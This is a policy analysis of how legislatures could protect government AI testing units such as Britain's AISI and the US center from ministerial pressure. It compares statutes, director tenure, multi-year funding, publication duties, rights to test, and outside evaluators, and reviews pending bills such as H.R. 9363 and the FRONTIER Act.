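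A shortage of experts could make separation even harder. After the Detroit dispute, congressional staff studied whether to split the AEC and advised against it, mainly because they thought too few qualified people would want a purely regulatory job. AI testers are also scarce. A new agency would have to persuade the testers at AISI or the US center to move with their work, and those who refused could probably find a better-paid job at a company whose models they had been testing.

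## Designs that protect a unit's judgment

When Andy Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, he changed which minister could pressure its testers. Legislators can limit what any minister may do to a testing unit through at least eight protections, from a statute to an evaluator outside the executive. AISI and the US center have almost none of them.

### A place in law

If a unit is set up by statute, a minister alone cannot close it or rewrite its duties. The EU AI Office has this protection, but AISI and the US center do not. Congress has never formally authorized the center, according to FedScoop. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for an AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill could protect AISI's work or hand it to the new regulator. If the regulator took over the work, companies might be less willing to share unreleased models, because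 the body that tested the models could also fine the companies.

In the United States, the most advanced proposal for the center is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with a Democrat and three other Republicans. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for that vote, would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Its director would have to evaluate both American systems and those of foreign adversaries, so a secretary could not limit testing to Chinese models.

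A statute protects every duty written into it, including promotional ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' record of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as ensuring "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation. The committee's text makes supporting that leadership one of the center's three main activities. If the bill became law, Howard Lutnick could no longer rewrite the center's mandate in a press release, but a successor who wanted a purely scientific center could not drop the competitive work either.

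The bill also leaves ways to narrow the center's work. Within 180 days, the director would have to define which AI systems the law covers, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and others. A narrow definition would exclude models without any change to the statute. The law would also expire after five years, so opponents could end it by blocking renewal.

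Officials may support a statute because they expect it to lock in the role they prefer for the center. At a House hearing in January, Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should make the center permanent. He wanted it to focus on standards, which he said would help the technology spread, and did not ask for stronger tests (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*).

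### Protecting the director

A director with a fixed term, whom ministers can remove only for misconduct or neglect, can report bad news without risking the job. The leaders of AISI and the US center have no such protection, and H.R. 9363 would not add it. Under the bill, the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director for no set term, so the White House could still have removed Collin Burns within four days.

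Even a fixed term may not be enough to protect a unit's judgment. In January 2025 the British government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for growth. Bokkerink had served less than half of a five-year term, but he stepped down, so nobody had to show that he had neglected his duties. The competitive motive was much more open than in Burns's case, and the authority had far more formal independence than AISI has.

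Ministers could reasonably reply that an elected government may set a regulator's priorities. The change of chair did not determine the outcome of any particular merger case, because independent panel members made the final decisions in the authority's in-depth investigations. A testing unit could copy this arrangement by having named scientists sign each finding and not allowing the director to overrule them.

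In the United States, the Supreme Court has limited how far Congress can protect an agency's independence. In March 2025, Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds the law allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists *Trump v. Slaughter* among the decisions that have put new constraints on the independence of federal agencies, and predicts that neutral technical oversight by those agencies will erode significantly.

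A director who only tests models may still be easier to protect from removal than a trade commissioner, who helps make rules and bring cases against companies. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court accepted removal protection for a special prosecutor, whom it regarded as an inferior officer with limited duties. Congress could argue that the same exception applies to the center's director, who would have no power to regulate and would answer to a department head. That argument would be much weaker for a director who could block a release, so American testers may not be able to have both legal power and job protection.

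The Slaughter case concerned who may hold an office, so Congress should still be able to give the office duties, such as publishing reports. It can also require the president to explain a dismissal, though presidents can ignore that requirement. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside departments, without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

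### Money for several years

Multi-year funding prevents a minister from cutting a unit's budget because of the previous year's findings. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could appropriate less. The full six years would total $120 million, less than the extra £120 million the Treasury promised AISI in October 2026.

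Roll Call reports that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the committee text's limit of 15 specialists the center could hire outside the normal pay rules.

Fees from companies would make the center less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies. A fixed, mandatory levy on every large developer would reduce this problem, since no company could withdraw its money after a bad result. Even secure funding would not stop the executive from leaving posts empty.

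### A duty to publish

Under a default duty to publish, anyone who wanted to withhold a report would need a legal ground. Suppose British law gave AISI 60 days from the end of a test to publish the results. Calder, the invented developer, would have that time to repair the safeguards that failed in 18 of 20 attempts, and AISI would then have to publish, whatever ministers thought. AISI could leave out the prompts for security reasons, but only if someone outside the government, such as a retired judge with security clearance, agreed.

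H.R. 9363 contains no such duty. Under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director may release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". This would at least give the choice to the director rather than the White House, and another clause sends publications through NIST's normal internal review. But the director could not publish information from a company without its consent. A company could argue that this covers the results of any test on a model it had supplied. The consent requirement could therefore turn a company's informal influence over publication into a legal veto.

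Officials can also get around a deadline by never declaring a report finished, or by running the test in a classified setting. Parliament or Congress could prevent the first by counting the 60 days from the last day of testing. For classified results, the unit could publish a notice that a report exists and that an outside reviewer has agreed that it should stay secret, so readers could tell whether a month had no findings or secret ones.

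### A right to test

The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, whereas AISI and the US center have to ask. On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would create a legal right to test models in the United States, but would give it to the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than the US center. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA access before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible extension of another 30, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model.

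If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless reviews, but an administration that wants a quick launch could leave the reviewers short of staff and let the time run out, without changing any of their findings. Requiring the agency to publish its reason for missing a deadline would make this harder.

The law would also have to require a minimum period of access, enough computing power and a version of the model without safeguards. Otherwise, a company could comply by offering two days with the public version.

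### Answers from ministers and a line to the legislature

A minister who must respond to a finding in writing can still decline to act on it, but he has to say so. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, has no power over ministers, but the Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to lay a response to its yearly progress report before Parliament by a fixed date. In the United States, the transportation secretary has 90 days to respond to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules.

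Duties to respond to a unit's findings produce many empty answers. If AISI reported Calder's 18 failures, the minister could reply that he had "noted the findings with interest". A stricter law would require him to say what he had done, or why he had done nothing, and whether the state had a financial interest in the company. He could still let Calder launch, but he would have publicly accepted the risk before anyone knew the outcome.

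If testers can report directly to the legislature, they can raise problems without going through a minister. AISI's directors cannot do this, because British civil servants speak on their minister's behalf when they appear before a parliamentary committee. The head of the National Audit Office, by contrast, is an officer of the House of Commons and reports to Parliament on government spending. Parliament could give the head of AISI a similar status.

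Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary, not the director, would send Congress a yearly report on the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, and on the state of international competition. The bill would require White House interagency meetings on AI policy to include the director, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This access would have helped in June 2026, when the center's findings had little influence on the decision about Anthropic's models. But if the pressure came from the White House, the director would have no equivalent way to send assessments outside the executive branch.

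Congress has its own competitiveness goals. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. The advantage of reporting to Congress is that its members disagree, so at least some of them will usually want to hear bad news.

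### Evaluators outside the executive

A second evaluator whom ministers don't control can repeat a test or reveal that the government's testers have stopped reporting. Private organizations such as METR already do some of this work, but a company can limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. The proposals below are meant to reduce evaluators' dependence on companies.

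The Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse in September 2026. It would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in and assign an auditor to each audit. Calder could no longer hire a friendly firm or drop one that had criticized it. But a developer that disliked the system could stay out. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and whoever appointed its head could influence which auditors got the difficult cases.

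Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a stronger version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed private verifier that could see unredacted records at any time. These would be developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. The verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

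The developer would still choose and presumably pay its verifier. The standard could also allow competitiveness to influence the assessment, because safety measures would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An assessor who counted national leadership as a benefit could approve a more dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of licensing verifiers, and doesn't mention the US center. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for creating this position in one line, with no authorized budget or special hiring powers. The commerce secretary alone would choose the under secretary, whereas the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The same post reports that Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, has left, so the new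 office would be looking for experts while the center is losing them.

Another option is a research laboratory that the government funds but a private organization runs, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's example of a larger one is a software laboratory with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Such a laboratory can pay more than the civil service. Experts quoted in the proposal advise sponsors to set the research goals but leave the methods to the scientists. That would protect how the tests are done, but the department would still choose what to study, and the proposal ties the laboratory's mission to national competitiveness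 and the promotion of American exports.

State governments are outside the federal executive, so a White House that wants faster releases cannot alone repeal the frontier model safety laws passed by California, New York and Illinois. But the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. AISI also serves as an outside evaluator for the United States, since it tests many of the same models and does not answer to the White House.

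### Where the proposals stand

Congress had passed none of these bills by the start of December 2026. The table lists each proposal and its most important protection for the testers.

| Proposal | Main protection | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A statutory center | House Science Committee approved it on 25 June |
| Great American AI Act | A center outside NIST, with more money | Draft of June, which its authors split into 11 bills |
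| FRONTIER Act | Licensed outside verifiers | Introduced on 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | A legal right to test, for the NSA | Introduced on 10 November |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Neutral choice of auditors | Policy paper of 28 September |
| UK AI bill and single regulator | A statute | Committee recommendation of September |

The largest of the American proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also have let the commerce secretary appoint the center's director, without a fixed term. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its drafters split it up because as many as eight committees would have had to consider the whole bill. In September, Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a vote in December. In late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti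 reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress opened on 3 January. The text it described gave the center $100 million a year, the same amount as the June draft and five times what the committee approved.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from February, would also create a center at NIST. According to an unofficial summary, Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require reports and audits from Congress's auditors and an inspector general. In November, House Republicans proposed a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that a majority of the board would have to vote to open an investigation. The board would be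 part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so it would still be inside the executive.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January lapses and must be reintroduced. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, enough to control the agenda but short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other plans for the new Congress, including an independent AI safety agency and a NIST-led testing process.

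Moving the center out of NIST or the Commerce Department is further off. H.R. 9363 only permits the secretary to study making it a separate agency within Commerce. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered the Energy, State and Defense departments. Energy has supercomputers and experience with secret weapons research, but it also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role. Any new department would have its own goals, some of which could also conflict with the center's findings.

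### The instruments applied to five events

The table below applies the eight instruments to five events. "Prevented" means an instrument would probably have stopped the event, and "exposed" means it would have put on record something that officials or a company could otherwise have left unexplained. No company is known to have cut off AISI or the US center, so the last event is the European Commission's long wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos.

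| Event | Statute | Protected director | Multi-year money | Duty to publish | Right to test | Written answer | Line to legislature | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate rewritten, June 2025 | Prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Director removed, April 2026 | No effect | Exposed | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Exposed | No effect |
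| Reports halted, June 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevented | No effect | No effect | Exposed | Exposed |
| Finding bypassed, June 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Exposed | No effect | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Access withheld, 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Exposed | Prevented | No effect | Exposed | No effect |

More funding, or more secure funding, would not have changed any of the five events. The government did not use budget cuts to rewrite the mandate, remove Burns or halt the reports, and a better-funded center would still have had to obey. More money would still help the center test more models, and secure funding might make its staff less cautious.

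A legally protected director is listed only as "exposed" because Burns had barely started, or had not yet started, when the White House removed him. Legal protection often begins only with a formal appointment, and the Supreme Court might not uphold it anyway. Requiring the White House to give reasons for the removal would still have been useful, because outsiders had to infer from newspaper reports that it objected to Burns's time at Anthropic.

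The duty to publish would not have covered every halted report. Officials had a plausible security reason to withhold some results on cyberattacks, and an independent reviewer might have agreed. Withholding the center's findings on Chinese propaganda would have been much harder to justify.

None of these protections would have stopped officials from acting without the center's findings in the Fable case. The dispute took about a day, from Amazon's call to Lutnick's order, and most of them take weeks to work. The FRONTIER Act would come closest, because it would require the commerce secretary to explain in writing any order against a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent, and it could challenge the order in court. But the secretary could still base the order on the NSA's judgment without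 asking the center.

An outside evaluator would not have changed access to Mythos, since Anthropic could have refused it too. If AISI had to publish every result but still depended on voluntary access, some companies would stop supplying unreleased models. A right to test would therefore have to come before or alongside a strict duty to publish.

### What protection costs

A tester outside the government's inner circle may learn fewer secrets. Intelligence agencies share information about weapons and attacks with people they trust, and could reasonably trust a unit less if the law required it to publish. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A protected unit could employ staff with clearances, but the agencies would still decide how much to tell them.

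Legal protections such as notice periods, hearings and outside reviews are useful when officials are wrong, but they can delay action when a model really is dangerous. To reduce this delay, the FRONTIER Act allows officials to issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence. The order expires after 45 days. New institutions also take time to set up. According to the Federation of American Scientists, recent government-funded laboratories have needed about 18 months, long enough for developers to release several generations of models.

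Voters choose governments partly for their economic policies, and they can't vote out a scientist with an eight-year term. If the head of a unit ignored cyberattacks to pursue a favorite theory, ministers would need some way to intervene. They could keep the right to set broad priorities if they did so publicly and could not change a test already under way. Ministers could also keep the decision to restrict a model, so that the law protected only what the testers found and reported.

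The most serious risk is that an independent unit loses influence over decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit close to the prime minister reports 60% of severe findings without softening them and he acts on 80% of those, so he acts properly on 48% of all severe findings. A separate unit might report 95% without softening them but get action on only 40% of those, or 38% of the total. In this example, independence gives the public more accurate reports but leads to worse decisions.

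### An adviser and a separate tester

Governments could avoid part of this trade-off by dividing the work between two bodies. A small team of advisers would work closely with the head of government, explain findings and push for action. The testers would work in a separate body, under a statute that gives them a right to access models and a duty to publish their findings. The advisers would see each report a day or two before publication but could not edit it.

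In the same example, the testers would report 95% of severe findings honestly. If the advisers got action on 80% of those, the prime minister would act properly on 76% of all severe findings, compared with 48% for the single unit close to him. The advisers would probably be less persuasive than that, since a leader might resent reports that embarrassed him in public. But the divided system would still do better if he acted on more than about half of the findings that reached him.

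This design works because publication limits how far an adviser can distort a finding. An adviser who also worked on growth could tell the prime minister that Calder's safeguards were adequate, but journalists and members of Parliament could read about the 18 failures. An adviser who exaggerated the failures would face the same check. If a result had to stay secret, the outside reviewer and a parliamentary committee with clearance could compare the report with the advice.

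American aviation has used a similar division for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its conclusions, while the Federal Aviation Administration decides which rules to change. The board is known for its expertise and has the public's attention after a crash. AI testers would have a harder time building that reputation, because they would mostly be warning about things that have not happened.

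The division also has practical problems. Good testers are scarce, and the best might prefer to work near the president. The American government's plan to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House would strengthen the advisers but weaken the testers. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn already finds the role of government evaluators unclear, because officials also encourage companies to check themselves or hire outsiders. Assessments from White House advisers could add to the confusion unless the law assigned testing to one body.

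Britain is closer to this design. In September the government said it would appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister, and it could choose someone with no control over AISI's tests or publications. AISI could keep sending its reports directly to Burnham. But Parliament would have to pass an act to give AISI a right of access to models and a duty to publish, and to stop a later prime minister from merging the two jobs again.
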